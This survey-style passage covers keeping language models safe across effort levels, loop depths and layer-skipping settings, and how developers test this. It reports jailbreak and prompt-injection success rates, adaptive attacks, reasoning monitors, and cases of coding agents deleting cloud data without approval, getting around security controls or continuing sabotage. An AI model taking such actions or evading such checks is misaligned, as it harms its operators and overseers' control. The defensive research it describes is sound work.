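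With thinking off, the model's reasoning block is empty. The proposed explanation for thinking mode's effect is that this empty block helps the model refuse, and written reasoning draws attention away from it. In Qwen3-4B, internal vectors separated harmful from harmless requests in both modes, but they clearly separated refusals from compliance only with thinking off, especially at the empty block. Some attention heads focus on this block as the answer begins, and removing them weakened the refusal signal more than removing random heads did. The evidence compares an empty block with a full one, so it doesn't show what happens as the reasoning grows from 1,000 tokens to 10,000.

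Yan and colleagues propose that mathematics training can weaken refusals because reasoning and refusal share neurons. The neurons most important for safety changed more during this training than comparison neurons did. The overlap was greater when models trained on the effort-minimising solutions, and it correlated with how much safety a model lost. If this is right, a developer may be able to train a model to reason at length without weakening its refusals, provided that the training examples don't teach it to minimise effort.

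## Training a model to be safe at every setting

When training at one compute setting leaves a model unsafe at others, training at all of them does not always fix the problem. Wang and colleagues trained looped models with LoopDPO, which averages the preference loss over all four recurrent depths. It did no better than ordinary DPO, which trains only the last depth. Attacks on the 1.4B Ouro model succeeded 21.89% of the time after LoopDPO and 21.06% after DPO. More elaborate methods have made models much safer, but researchers have rarely built new attacks against the models they trained.

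### Why averaging the loss fails

Unlike DPO, LoopDPO trains depth 1 directly, but attacks at depth 1 succeeded about equally often after either method. The rates were 19.75% after LoopDPO and 19.18% after DPO for the 1.4B model, and 33.27% and 33.52% for the 2.6B model. A lack of training at shallow depths therefore can't be the only reason these attacks succeed.

The loss itself is probably part of it. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the DPO loss at depth d is

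p_d = −log σ(β [r_d(y⁺) − r_d(y⁻)])

where r_d(y) is how much training has raised the log-probability of answer y at that depth, σ is the logistic function, and β is a scaling constant. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains on the rejected one, whether or not either is safe. Only 10,813 of the 73,907 training pairs, or 15%, contain one safe and one unsafe answer. LoopDPO applies this weak signal about safety at four depths instead of one.

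A clearer training signal for safety doesn't help much either if it is applied only at the last depth. SafeDPO drops pairs in which both answers are unsafe and ranks the rest by safety first, but it trains only depth 4. After SafeDPO, attacks succeeded 20.85% of the time on the smaller model and 44.30% on the larger one, compared with 21.06% and 44.93% after DPO.

### How SafeBridge works

SafeBridge, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, changes both the model and the loss. Because an update that helps one depth can harm another, it gives depths 2, 3 and 4 some parameters of their own. After each layer k, it computes

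z = u ⊙ [1 + tanh(a_d,k)] + b_d,k

where u is the layer's output and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vectors a and b are separate for every depth and layer. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, each entry of u can shrink towards zero or grow to almost twice its size before b shifts it. Both vectors start at zero, so at first they change nothing.

A gated link, the "bridge", also carries the model's state after the second pass directly to a later pass:

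h_d = Norm(z_d + tanh(v_d) ⊙ h_2)

Here z_d is the output of the last layer in pass d, and v_d is a trained gate that also starts at zero. The link feeds depths 3 and 4 in the 1.4B model, and only depth 3 in the 2.6B model. It starts from depth 2 because the model had behaved more safely there. In the 1.4B model, however, safety tuning had also caused by far the most false refusals at depth 2. The link and the separate adjustments add only about 0.02% to the parameter count, but training also updates the original weights.

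The new loss uses a safety label for every answer, with η = 1 if the answer is safe and η = −1 if it is unsafe. For each answer, SafeBridge computes a score q and a penalty b:

q = η β r_d(y)

b = log(1 + e^(1 − q))

The score rises when a safe answer becomes more likely or an unsafe one less likely. The penalty falls as q rises, from 1.31 at q = 0 to 0.69 at q = 1 and 0.13 at q = 3. If both answers in a pair are harmful, the penalty makes both less likely, whereas DPO would favour one of them. SafeBridge gives this penalty a weight of 0.85 and the DPO loss a weight of 0.15.

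To combine the depths, SafeBridge uses a *smooth maximum*, which stays close to the largest loss:

SM(w) = τ log[(1/3) Σ_d e^(w_d/τ)]

Suppose the losses at the three depths are 0.2, 0.2 and 2.0, and the temperature τ is 0.1, the value used in the experiments. The mean loss is 0.8. The smooth maximum is about 1.89, and nearly all of its gradient comes from the worst depth. SafeBridge averages the smooth maximum with the mean, so the worst depth gets about two thirds of the total weight and the other two get about a sixth each. With the mean alone, each depth would get a third.

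A final term penalises the model when an answer's q falls from depth 2 to 3 or from 3 to 4. But q measures improvement at the same depth since this training began. If the model started out much less safe at depth 3 than at depth 2, it could improve equally at both, avoid the penalty and still be less safe at depth 3.

### SafeBridge's results at each depth

Across all 192 combinations, attack success fell to 4.56% for the smaller model and 9.85% for the larger one. The next table breaks down attack success by the depth at which the model answered and adds false refusal rates.

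| Model | Measure | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | Plain harmful requests, unsafe | 14.96% | 0.30% | 0.00% | 0.25% |
| 1.4B | Attacks, successful | 12.07% | 0.98% | 1.05% | 4.16% |
| 1.4B | XSTest, false refusals | 5.60% | 51.60% | 20.80% | 6.00% |
| 1.4B | OR-Bench-Hard, false refusals | 4.70% | 11.22% | 22.82% | 14.10% |
| 2.6B | Plain harmful requests, unsafe | 16.66% | 1.00% | 0.88% | 1.50% |
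| 2.6B | Attacks, successful | 14.13% | 7.66% | 9.35% | 8.26% |
| 2.6B | XSTest, false refusals | 2.00% | 20.80% | 14.80% | 10.40% |
| 2.6B | OR-Bench-Hard, false refusals | 3.79% | 18.27% | 10.46% | 8.57% |

Depth 1 is the least safe depth in both models and the only one that SafeBridge doesn't train directly. Its safety improves only because it shares layers with the other depths. In the smaller model, attacks at depth 1 succeed at more than two and a half times the overall average rate. An operator could prevent these attacks by never letting the model answer after only one pass. This would lower the attack success rate at the worst setting to 4.16% for the smaller model and 9.35% for the larger one.

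The smaller model still refuses half of XSTest's harmless questions at depth 2, compared with 63.2% after DPO and 7.6% before any tuning. On OR-Bench-Hard, false refusals at depths 3 and 4 are two to three times as common as after SFT. Training with safety labels may make the model more cautious in general. SafeDPO also uses these labels and gives similar rates of false refusal without a link from depth 2, so that link probably isn't the main cause.

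Some of the improvement on harmful requests, including the fall from 54.30% after DPO to 1.50% on plain requests to the larger model, may come from a change in format. In the examples that Wang and colleagues print, the SafeBridge model refuses at depth 4 without first drafting the kind of harmful outline that the DPO model wrote.

General ability didn't drop at depth 4, where the smaller model scored 80.82% on GSM8K, up from 78.17% before any tuning. The researchers didn't test ability at the other depths, so a low attack success rate there could partly reflect lost ability.

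### Which parts matter

Wang and colleagues also trained versions of the smaller model with one part removed and tested them on JailbreakBench.

| Version | Average attack success | Worst depth | Worst combination | Safe at one depth, harmful at the next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBridge | 4.40% | 11.92% | 24.00% | 1.83% |
| No separate adjustments | 15.35% | 25.25% | 59.00% | 3.17% |
| No link from depth 2 | 7.69% | 15.83% | 31.00% | 7.17% |
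| No safety labels | 20.83% | 29.67% | 47.00% | 4.08% |
| No smooth maximum | 6.75% | 18.42% | 29.00% | 2.46% |
| No ordinary mean | 9.13% | 15.33% | 27.00% | 6.17% |
| No penalty for falling safety | 5.19% | 13.83% | 33.00% | 3.29% |

The "worst combination" is the highest success rate across all combinations of attack method, the depth the attack was built for, and the depth at which the model answered. For the full method, this rate is 24%, more than five times the average.

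Safety labels make the largest difference on average, followed by the separate adjustments. The benefit from the labels supports the view that LoopDPO's loss was part of its problem. The smooth maximum mostly helps the worst depth, as intended. The penalty for falling safety has a smaller effect than its name suggests, and removing it causes fewer reversals between depths than removing the link from depth 2 does. These appear to be single training runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Testing a version with safety labels at every depth but no architectural changes would show whether LoopDPO needed anything more than a better loss.

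### Reused attacks

Wang and colleagues tested SafeBridge, like the SFT and DPO models, only with their existing collection of attacks. Someone attacking SafeBridge directly could search for prompts that get past its particular defences.

Even with the reused attacks, someone who tries the versions built for all four depths gets past the larger SafeBridge model on 24–26% of requests, depending on the attack method, compared with 72–87% after DPO.

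### SafeDepth: training the router

SafeBridge changes how the layers behave. Another option in a layer-skipping model is to change which layers run. Li and Harris do this with SafeDepth, which adds a router and adapters to all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and keeps the original weights frozen.

Each adapter first learns to match the size and direction of the output of the layer it replaces. As in FlexiDepth, a skipped layer still stores the token's keys and values. The router decides whether to run or skip each layer for each token, based on the token's vector, the layer's position, and whether the model is in prefill or decoding. It uses the phase because skipping layers affects safety very differently in prefill than in decoding.

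The router and adapters then train together on Tulu-v2, the general instruction data that FlexiDepth uses. The loss rewards accurate predictions, agreement with the full-depth model and low computation, but has no term for harm.

The final stage adds safety and changes only the router. An unsafe answer doesn't reveal which of the many routing decisions caused it, so Li and Harris search for the cause by experiment:

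1. They take a request that the model answers unsafely, change one layer's decisions for all the prompt tokens, and generate the answer again.
2. If the new answer is safe, they go back to the original routing and change the decision for one token at a time in that layer, generating a complete answer each time.
3. They keep a change if it leads to a safe, complete answer that doesn't get stuck in repetition. If no single change works, they try small combinations.

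Searching by layer first greatly reduces the number of answers to generate. A 100-token prompt involves 3,200 decisions in prefill, so testing each one separately would take 3,200 new answers. Testing 32 whole layers takes 32 answers, plus 100 for each layer that looks promising. Skipping a layer can make an answer safer or less safe.

The router then learns to prefer the changes that worked. If P is the set of successful changes, C is the set of all changes tested and S(G) is the router's score for change G, the main part of the loss for one request is

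−log [Σ_(G in P) e^(S(G)) / Σ_(G in C) e^(S(G))]

With three candidates that have equal scores and one success, the loss is about 1.10. Raising the successful candidate's score by 2 lowers the loss to 0.24. Another term preserves the routing on requests the model already handles well, including harmless ones. After each update, the researchers repeat the search, because changing an early decision alters the vectors that later decisions depend on. In normal use, the router chooses directly, without a search or a judge.

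### SafeDepth compared with FlexiDepth and the full model

| Measure | Llama, full depth | FlexiDepth | SafeDepth |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks, unsafe | 9.00% | 55.44% | 25.25% |
| JailbreakBench attacks, unsafe | 4.50% | 41.00% | 21.00% |
| WildJailbreak, unsafe | 8.33% | 41.67% | 30.21% |
| HarmBench, plain requests, unsafe | 3.77% | 11.95% | 5.72% |
| StrongREJECT, unsafe | 0.32% | 1.60% | 0.92% |
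| XSTest, false refusals | 4.40% | 12.00% | 4.00% |
| GSM8K, correct | 70.36% | 65.66% | 66.64% |
| MMLU, correct | 66.95% | 65.52% | 58.79% |

SafeDepth roughly halves FlexiDepth's unsafe answers on the two sets of jailbreaks at the top of the table, and it also refuses fewer of XSTest's harmless questions. But it still gives unsafe answers about three times as often as the full-depth model on one of those jailbreak sets and about five times as often on the other.

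The improvement on WildJailbreak is less certain. SafeDepth gave 29 unsafe answers to 96 requests, for a 95% interval of 21.9–40.0%, which overlaps with FlexiDepth's. DiffSkip gave 30, only one more, although most of its answers got stuck in repetition and SafeDepth's mostly didn't. (SafeDepth's rates on plain HarmBench requests and StrongREJECT don't match a whole number of answers from test sets of the size that fits the other models, but the discrepancies are below a tenth of a percentage point.)

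SafeDepth also loses more ability on MMLU than on GSM8K, with an MMLU score eight points below the full model's. It does 30% less matrix work than the full model on GSM8K but 35% more on WildJailbreak, because its answers there are about twice as long.

Without the final stage, the unsafe-response rate on WildJailbreak was 46.80% and the false-refusal rate on XSTest was 15.20%. With it, false refusals fell to 4.00%, which is a fair comparison. Unsafe responses fell by 17 points, but some of that drop could come from a difference in prompts. A rate of 46.80% is impossible with 96 prompts and fits 117 out of 250, so Li and Harris seem to have compared results from two different prompt sets, as they did in their experiment on restoring layers.

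### Safety that depends on routing

SafeDepth's final stage changes only the router, so any gain from that stage depends on routing. Research on *mixture-of-experts* models suggests why such gains could be fragile. These models replace the MLP in each layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. OLMoE, for example, has 64 experts per layer and uses eight for each token. The amount of computation stays about the same, but the choice of experts varies with the input.

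Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, gave OLMoE ordinary safety training that updated all its weights. It then responded harmlessly to 99–100% of prompts from three jailbreak methods, up from 10–47%. But when the researchers made it process the prompt with the routing it had used before safety training, the rate dropped to 54–61%. The training evidently worked partly by sending jailbreaks to different experts, and it left some of the experts that produced harmful answers largely uncorrected.

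Their own method, RASA, tries to correct those experts directly. It pairs a plain harmful request that the model refuses with a jailbreak version that it answers. For each expert e in layer l, it computes

Δ_l,e = P(active | jailbreak) − P(active | plain request)

An expert active for 30% of the jailbreaks and 10% of the plain requests would have a Δ of 0.2. RASA selects the experts with the largest Δ and trains only those to refuse, with the router frozen. It then freezes the experts and trains the router to route the jailbreak more like the plain request. Training alternates between these two steps.

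After RASA, restoring the original routing lowered the harmless rate only from 100% to 94–96%. The comparison with ordinary training somewhat favours RASA, because RASA changes the routing much less, so restoring it is a smaller intervention. Other tests support the claim that the selected experts matter. Resetting them to their original weights cut the harmless rate from 100% to 31%, while resetting the same number of random experts cut it only to 92%. Copying the repaired experts into the untrained model raised its harmless rate from 10% to 74%.

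Liang and colleagues also built a new attack against the trained models, a test that is missing for SafeBridge. A program searched for suffixes that would make the model comply without using the repaired experts. The attack succeeded 85% of the time on the original model, 60% after ordinary safety training and 12% after RASA. Ordinary training had stopped almost all of the fixed jailbreaks, so a defence that works against old attacks can still fail against new ones.

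Training OLMoE with RASA on one jailbreak method often left it vulnerable to the other two, and protecting it against all three required training on a mix of them. That mix raised a larger Qwen model's false refusals on XSTest from 5% to 24%. About half of attacks still succeeded when the attacker adapted over several turns.

A similar test for SafeDepth would change some of the router's decisions, or make it skip more layers, and measure how quickly refusals disappear. Providers might well skip more layers to save money. Li and Harris report results for only one trained router, so it is unclear whether the model would stay safe if the compute budget changed even slightly.

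### Training across reasoning budgets

For reasoning models, the equivalent of LoopDPO is to train with many different budgets. *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* appears to be the only published attempt to do this for safety. The researchers started with L1 models, which are already trained to reason for a requested number of tokens. They added an instruction to each training prompt to think for a number of tokens drawn at random from 0 to 4,000. The reward combined Llama Guard's safety classification with a penalty for missing the requested length.

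Training with random budgets made the models safer, but they were still safer at longer budgets than at shorter ones. With 512 tokens of reasoning, one trained model gave safe answers to only about 40% of the test's jailbreak prompts. The reward didn't favor equal safety across budgets, and as with LoopDPO, a good result at one setting can make up for a bad one at another. A smooth maximum over several budgets for the same prompt would give the worst result more weight.

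The experiment was also small, with 60 test prompts, so the 95% interval around 40% runs from about 29% to 53%. Llama Guard supplied both the reward and the final score, so the models may partly have learned to give answers that score well on it. Compressing the weights to 4-bit precision cut the 40% figure to 10%, which suggests that a provider should test two ways of saving computation together before combining them, even if it has tested each separately.

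Random budgets are practical in ordinary reasoning training too. *BudgetThinker* (2025) trains R1 models with budgets that shrink from 6,000 tokens to 2,000, then with a random mix of four budgets. It tests them at budgets from 500 to 10,000 tokens, a much wider range than in training. The experiments measure reasoning performance and whether the model keeps to its budget. A developer could add a safety reward to such training, but no one appears to have published a version that does so across a commercial model's effort levels.

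More often, researchers try to make a model safer at only one setting. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) found that Qwen3-8B was less safe with thinking on than off. On questions about deception, its safety score was 0.71 with thinking and 0.90 without. Reinforcement learning raised its average safety score with thinking on from 0.73 to 0.81. The paper doesn't report the trained model's score with thinking off, so we can't tell how the training affected safety at that setting.

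### Training a model to recover

A short budget can also cut off a model's reasoning after it has begun to plan a harmful answer but before it has reconsidered. One response is to train the model to recover from bad reasoning. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) begins by showing how much the start of the reasoning affects safety. R1-32B gave safe answers to 72.2% of StrongREJECT's requests by itself, but to only 35.1% when it had to continue from the first 200 words of a much smaller model's reasoning. The smaller model's rate rose from 14.0% to 51.1% when it continued from R1-32B's reasoning.

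Their method, RECAP, adds such openings to reinforcement learning. Some harmful training prompts come with the start of an unsafe chain of reasoning, and some harmless ones come with the start of an overcautious one. The model continues the reasoning and is rewarded only for its final answer, so it has to abandon the opening to score well. The update ignores the opening's tokens, which the model didn't write. Compared with the same training without flawed openings, RECAP raised safety scores by an average of 12.3% on plain harmful requests and 21.0% on jailbreaks. In the jailbreak tests, the model wrote all of its own reasoning. RECAP also made the models more helpful on harmless requests that sound alarming.

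*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) rewards the model's reasoning as well as its answer. With RECAP, a model can earn full reward for harmful reasoning followed by a refusal. Penalising harmful reasoning should matter most when users can read it, or when a budget might cut it off before the model decides to refuse.

Neither method trains on reasoning that software has cut short. A model needs tokens to recover from flawed reasoning, and Peng and colleagues found that RECAP models reconsider their reasoning more often than models with standard training, although they use a similar number of tokens overall. A cap that ends the reasoning before the model reconsiders could remove the step that makes it safe. Training could cover this case by giving the model a flawed opening, ending its reasoning after a random number of further tokens, and rewarding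 a safe answer. Testing existing RECAP models under budget forcing would take less compute and would show whether such training is necessary.

### Guards that read different layers

A provider could instead leave the model unchanged and add a guard that stops harmful answers. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang et al., 2026) describes a guard that reads the model's internal vectors and checks each token of the answer before the user sees it. For each token, a small router picks four layers to read. The guard combines the vectors from those layers with its record of earlier tokens and outputs a risk score.

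ADTGuard adapts its depth differently from SafeDepth. It always runs every layer of the protected model and varies only what the guard reads. Adding this adaptive reading alone to a simple classifier raised the F1 score for catching harmful answers as they appear only from 86.05 to 86.09. The largest gain, from 87.51 to 93.58, came from training targets that estimate where in an answer the harm begins instead of marking every token of a harmful answer as harmful. The complete guard added about 12% to the time for a typical long request.

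The guard was trained on vectors from a full-depth model, so it may not work on a model that skips layers or exits early. Some of the vectors it takes as input would come from an adapter, and others wouldn't exist. The probes that Chan and colleagues used on partial reasoning may also fail on a model that exits early, because they read the last layer, which such a model doesn't reach.

A separate guard model that reads only the text doesn't have this problem, because it runs the same way however the protected model produced its answer. It can also be about as accurate. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a separate 8-billion-parameter model, scored 92.78 on the benchmark where ADTGuard scored 93.57, and it scored higher than ADTGuard on one of the four others. However, running a second large model could use up much of the compute the provider saved by skipping layers in the first.

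## Testing safety across every setting a user can reach

A developer must test a model at every setting to know whether training has made it safe at all of them. OpenAI and Anthropic publish how some of their models' abilities change with reasoning effort, but the 2026 reports on GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 give most refusal results for a single setting or as an average over two.

### OpenAI's choice of effort levels

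In August 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers a slider that controls how much effort GPT-5.6 Sol puts into a response. The safety report for that update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), explains that the company runs all safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings in deployment, "to capture performance for the vast majority of usage". OpenAI runs capability evaluations at maximum effort to get an upper bound.

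Each choice makes sense by itself. Most people use the model at low effort, and a test for dangerous abilities should measure the model at its most capable. Low effort may also be the harder test of refusals, as it was for GPT-oss-120b, which fulfilled more hidden harmful requests at low effort than at high. But the results don't show how safe Sol is when a user changes the effort setting.

The two choices also produce results that can't be reliably combined, because someone who wants help with a weapon needs the model to comply and be capable of helping at the same setting. Suppose a model complies with 2% of such requests at its lowest effort and 6% at its highest. Combining the 2% with the capability score at maximum effort would underestimate the chance of getting the model's best help by a factor of three. If compliance falls with effort, the same combination would overestimate that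 chance.

Comparisons between models can also mislead when the models are tested at different effort levels. On biology requests in the most severe category, the share of acceptable answers rose from 94.3% for Sol's July version to 95.4% for the August version. On dual-use biology requests, it rose from 91.1% to 94.5%. OpenAI published the July figures with the original model, and if they come from a higher effort level, some of the difference could be due to effort and not to the new model.

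OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published with the July version, plots performance across effort levels for capabilities such as troubleshooting virology experiments and finding software vulnerabilities. But it reports only a single score per model for disallowed content and prompt injection.

Two of the results that do vary with reasoning length concern oversight. A monitoring model can generally infer more about a model's behaviour from longer reasoning. Models are also less able to control the form of longer reasoning, for instance by avoiding certain words on request. With about 5,000 tokens of reasoning, Sol succeeded 1.3% of the time and GPT-5.5 0.4%. A monitor that reads reasoning will therefore probably work worst when reasoning effort is low.

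### What a simulation of real traffic can miss

OpenAI also simulates deployment before releasing a model. It takes past ChatGPT conversations, has the new model rewrite the last reply, and counts how many new replies break its rules. The simulation uses a mix of effort levels representative of real use, so it covers settings the fixed tests leave out.

The result is still an average over traffic, which can hide a bad setting. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 0.05% of replies at most settings but in 0.5% at maximum effort, and 1% of traffic uses maximum effort. The average is then 0.0545%, only 9% higher than if every setting were equally safe. OpenAI estimates that the simulation's median error for disallowed content is a factor of 1.2, so a tenfold increase at one setting could go unnoticed. Sorting the simulated replies by effort level would reveal the increase if the sample included enough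 replies at maximum effort.

Coding agents may be riskier at high effort. In a simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work, Sol took seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5, although the rates were low. Such actions include deleting cloud data without approval and getting around security controls. OpenAI suspects that part of the increase comes from Sol's greater persistence at the highest effort levels, which its staff use widely. Rerunning the same tasks at each effort level would test this. In a later simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as Sol.

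Companies sometimes use safety results from one setting to judge another. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 but uses extra computation in parallel. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong proxies for Pro's, and tests Pro separately where it judges that the setting could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed. A small test at both settings would give OpenAI some evidence on which to base that judgement.

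### Anthropic's separate and pooled results

Anthropic introduced its effort parameter with Claude Opus 4.5. The model's *System Card* (2025) plots accuracy on programming problems at different effort levels. For harmful and harmless requests, it compares results with extended thinking on and off.

Thinking made Opus 4.5 slightly safer and slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests, especially those about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. In the three earlier models compared, thinking made such refusals less common. It improved safety more in one of them, Sonnet 4.5, which gave unsafe answers to 1.68% of harmful requests without thinking and 0.58% with it.

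By the time of Opus 5, the company was pooling the two modes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model gives a single harmless-response rate of 96.34% for developers who use the model without a system prompt. If half the tests used each mode, the remaining 3.66% could mean that the modes are equally unsafe. It could also mean that one mode fails 7.3% of the time and the other never does. (In the claude.ai app, Opus 5 always has thinking enabled, so those results cover one mode.)

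Anthropic evidently has separate results for at least some settings, since it attributes Opus 5's improvement in political even-handedness mainly to answers with thinking disabled. The company also runs an automated audit of about 3,200 sessions, in which another model investigates Opus 5 and can change Opus 5's effort level. The audit may find failures at unusual settings, but the investigating model chooses which levels to try, and the published scores are averages over all the sessions.

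The next table compares what the two companies report. Where a result has two figures, the first is with thinking on and the second with it off.

| Company and model | Test | Settings reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | Disallowed content, eight categories | Lowest effort | 76.5–99.7% acceptable |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | Prompt injection through connectors | Lowest effort | 100% resisted |
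| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | Prompt injection through search and function calls | Single score | 91.0% resisted |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.5 | Harmful requests | Thinking on and off | 99.85%, 99.70% harmless |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.5 | Harmless requests | Thinking on and off | 0.27%, 0.18% refused |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.5 | Prompt injection in coding, up to 200 attempts | Thinking on and off | 10.0%, 17.5% succeeded |
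| Anthropic, Opus 5 | Harmful requests, no system prompt | Both modes pooled | 96.34% harmless |
| Anthropic, Opus 5 | Malicious computer-use tasks | Both modes averaged | 93.75% refused |
| Anthropic, Opus 5 | Prompt injection in coding, per attempt | Thinking on and off | 0.56%, 0.41% succeeded |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.8 | Prompt injection in browsing, per attempt | Thinking on and off | 31.5%, 17.8% succeeded |
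| Anthropic, Opus 4.8 | The same, with added safeguards | Thinking on and off | 0.08%, 0.08% succeeded |

The last two rows show that safeguards outside the model can nearly remove a large difference between settings, but they don't always do so. In coding, similar safeguards cut successful attacks on Opus 4.8 to 2.09% with thinking and 4.11% without, so the model was still about twice as vulnerable with thinking off. At each setting, a developer should therefore test the model without safeguards to see how much depends on them, and test the complete service to see what users face.

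### Outside evaluators and official rules

The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 for willingness to sabotage AI safety research. According to the results Anthropic reproduces, every model in the comparison ran at the "xhigh" effort level. When Opus 5 was placed partway through a task that the model had apparently already begun to sabotage, it actively continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 samples. High effort is a sensible choice for studying research agents, but the result doesn't show how the model behaves at lower effort levels.

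Anthropic's compliance framework covers the EU AI Act's code of practice for general-purpose models and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. In explaining their choice of settings, OpenAI refers to how people use its models, and Anthropic describes the pooling as part of standardising its reports. Neither company cites a legal requirement. A rule that required safety evaluations without specifying settings would allow every practice in the table.

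### Listing the settings

A fuller test would start with a list of every way the service can process a request. The list should include effort levels, thinking modes, token limits, automatic routers, draft models with relaxed acceptance rules, and any other model that may answer. The developer can note whether the user, the provider or a router controls each entry. For a looped model with open weights, the list should also include depths that the stopping gate never selects.

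Testers can easily overlook fallback to another model. Classifiers can block a request to Opus 5 or send it to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's audit, this complete system did slightly worse on some measures than Opus 5 alone, because Opus 4.8 is less well aligned. Anthropic still considers the complete system safer, because Opus 4.8 is also less capable of giving dangerous help. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex similarly offer to retry some blocked prompts on a less capable model.

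How often fallback happens depends on the requests. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as finding no fallback in more than 95% of sessions with Claude Fable 5. But *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that on a test called Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks the model answered itself, 17.6% on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall, which implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. Harmful requests should trigger fallback more often than these tasks did, so a safety test needs to record which model produced each answer and score the models separately.

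### Running the same prompts at each setting

The developer can then send the same prompts to every setting, with the same judge and the same limit on answer length, which makes any change easier to attribute to the setting. The length limit can still distort the comparison, as it may have done for the tuned Ouro models, which sometimes drafted an answer before refusing. If the service samples its answers at random, the test should draw several per prompt, because a prompt that gets an unsafe answer one time in five will often pass a single try.

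For reasoning models, it is worth recording how many tokens the model actually used, because a higher effort level doesn't always produce more reasoning.

The report should give the failure rate at every setting, with the worst rate beside the average. Publishing only the worst rate would exaggerate the danger to ordinary users if hardly anyone uses the setting where it occurs.

False refusals need measuring at each setting as well, since they varied widely with depth in the safety-tuned Ouro models.

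Capability tests at each setting help to show whether a model is safe or just incapable of causing harm, a question that remains unresolved for early exit. To do this, the tests have to require written answers and not just multiple choice.

Tests at every setting also check whether maximum effort gives the upper bound on a model's performance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 includes a correction stating that the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, at high effort rather than max. Outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 5 sometimes overthought and did worse at higher effort. OpenAI found that its models sometimes optimised too narrowly at higher effort when asked to improve another model, which hurt their results. A developer who wants the upper bound should take the best score across all effort levels.

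### Building and replaying attacks

Fixed prompts underestimate what an attacker can do, so the next step is to build attacks separately for each setting. The attacker should get the same number of attempts and use the same search method at each setting. Otherwise, a setting may look robust only because the attacker tried less hard. A response at maximum effort can use many times more tokens than one at lower effort, so if attackers pay per token, a second comparison at equal cost would be useful.

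Some of Anthropic's published comparisons meet this standard better than others. In the coding test, the developers of the attacking system optimised it against earlier models and then used it on Opus 5. In the computer-use test, they optimised it directly against the test cases. In both tests, the attacking system made 200 attempts per scenario with thinking on and 200 with thinking off.

The choice of measure can change which setting looks worse. In the computer-use test, a single attempt against Opus 4.8 was slightly more likely to succeed with thinking on than with it off. But with repeated attempts, the attacks broke only 7 of the 14 scenarios with thinking on, compared with 9 with it off. The report should include both measures because some attackers get only one try and others can keep trying.

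The developer should then replay each attack at every other setting. In tests on Ouro, an attack built at one depth sometimes did better at another depth than the attacks built there. Replaying a finished attack takes much less compute than searching for a new one. The developer can then count the requests for which at least one attack succeeds at one or more settings. For a fair comparison, an attacker confined to a single setting should get the same total number of tries. Any advantage the unrestricted attacker still has comes from being able to switch settings.

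### How many prompts to use

Suppose a developer wants to show that two settings have the same failure rate to within three percentage points. An equivalence test of the kind Kadadekar used for speculative decoding must rule out both a rise and a fall of that size. If the true failure rate is p at both settings and each setting gets different prompts, the number of prompts needed per setting is about

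n = 2p(1 − p)(1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.03²

The 1.645 keeps the risk of wrongly declaring the settings equivalent to at most 5%. The 1.282 gives an 80% chance of passing when the two rates are equal. A developer who needs to rule out only an increase in failures can replace 1.282 with 0.842.

Using the same prompts at both settings usually reduces the number further. Prompts that pass at both settings or fail at both don't affect the difference between the two rates. Only those whose verdict changes matter. If d is the share of prompts whose verdict changes, the formula becomes

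n = d(1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.03²

If failures at the two settings were independent, d would equal 2p(1 − p), and pairing would save nothing in this calculation. In practice, the hardest prompts tend to fail at both settings, so d is smaller.

| Design | Prompts at a 5% failure rate | Prompts at a 10% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts, rule out a rise or a fall | 900 | 1,700 |
| Different prompts, rule out only a rise | 650 | 1,240 |
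| Same prompts, 6% of verdicts change | 570 | 570 |
| Same prompts, 3% of verdicts change | 290 | 290 |

The developer has to estimate d in a small trial, and planning for a value above the estimate is safer. If 6 of 200 verdicts change, the estimate is 3%, but the 95% interval runs from 1.4% to 6.4%. Planning for 6.4% would take about 610 prompts. With so few changed verdicts, the formula is only a rough guide, and the final analysis should use an exact method.

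A three-point margin is also wide for a model that rarely fails, since a rise from 1% to just under 4% would fall within it. Narrowing the margin to half a point at a 1% failure rate takes about 6,800 different prompts per setting. Anthropic reported margins of error of about 0.05 percentage points for Opus 4.5's responses to harmful requests in each thinking mode, so big developers can evidently run tests of this size, at least with fixed prompts.

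Related prompts provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Suppose 900 prompts consist of 90 requests, each in ten jailbreak templates, and verdicts on the same request have a correlation of 0.3. The test then provides about as much information as 243 unrelated prompts. Using more requests and fewer templates would help, but the developer would learn less about each template.

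### Testing several settings against a limit

Showing that every setting is equivalent to a baseline takes more prompts than testing one pair of settings. A model with five effort levels needs four comparisons with the baseline. If each comparison has an 80% chance of passing and the results are independent, all four pass 41% of the time. With a 5% failure rate, raising the chance that all four pass to 80% takes about 1,350 different prompts per setting.

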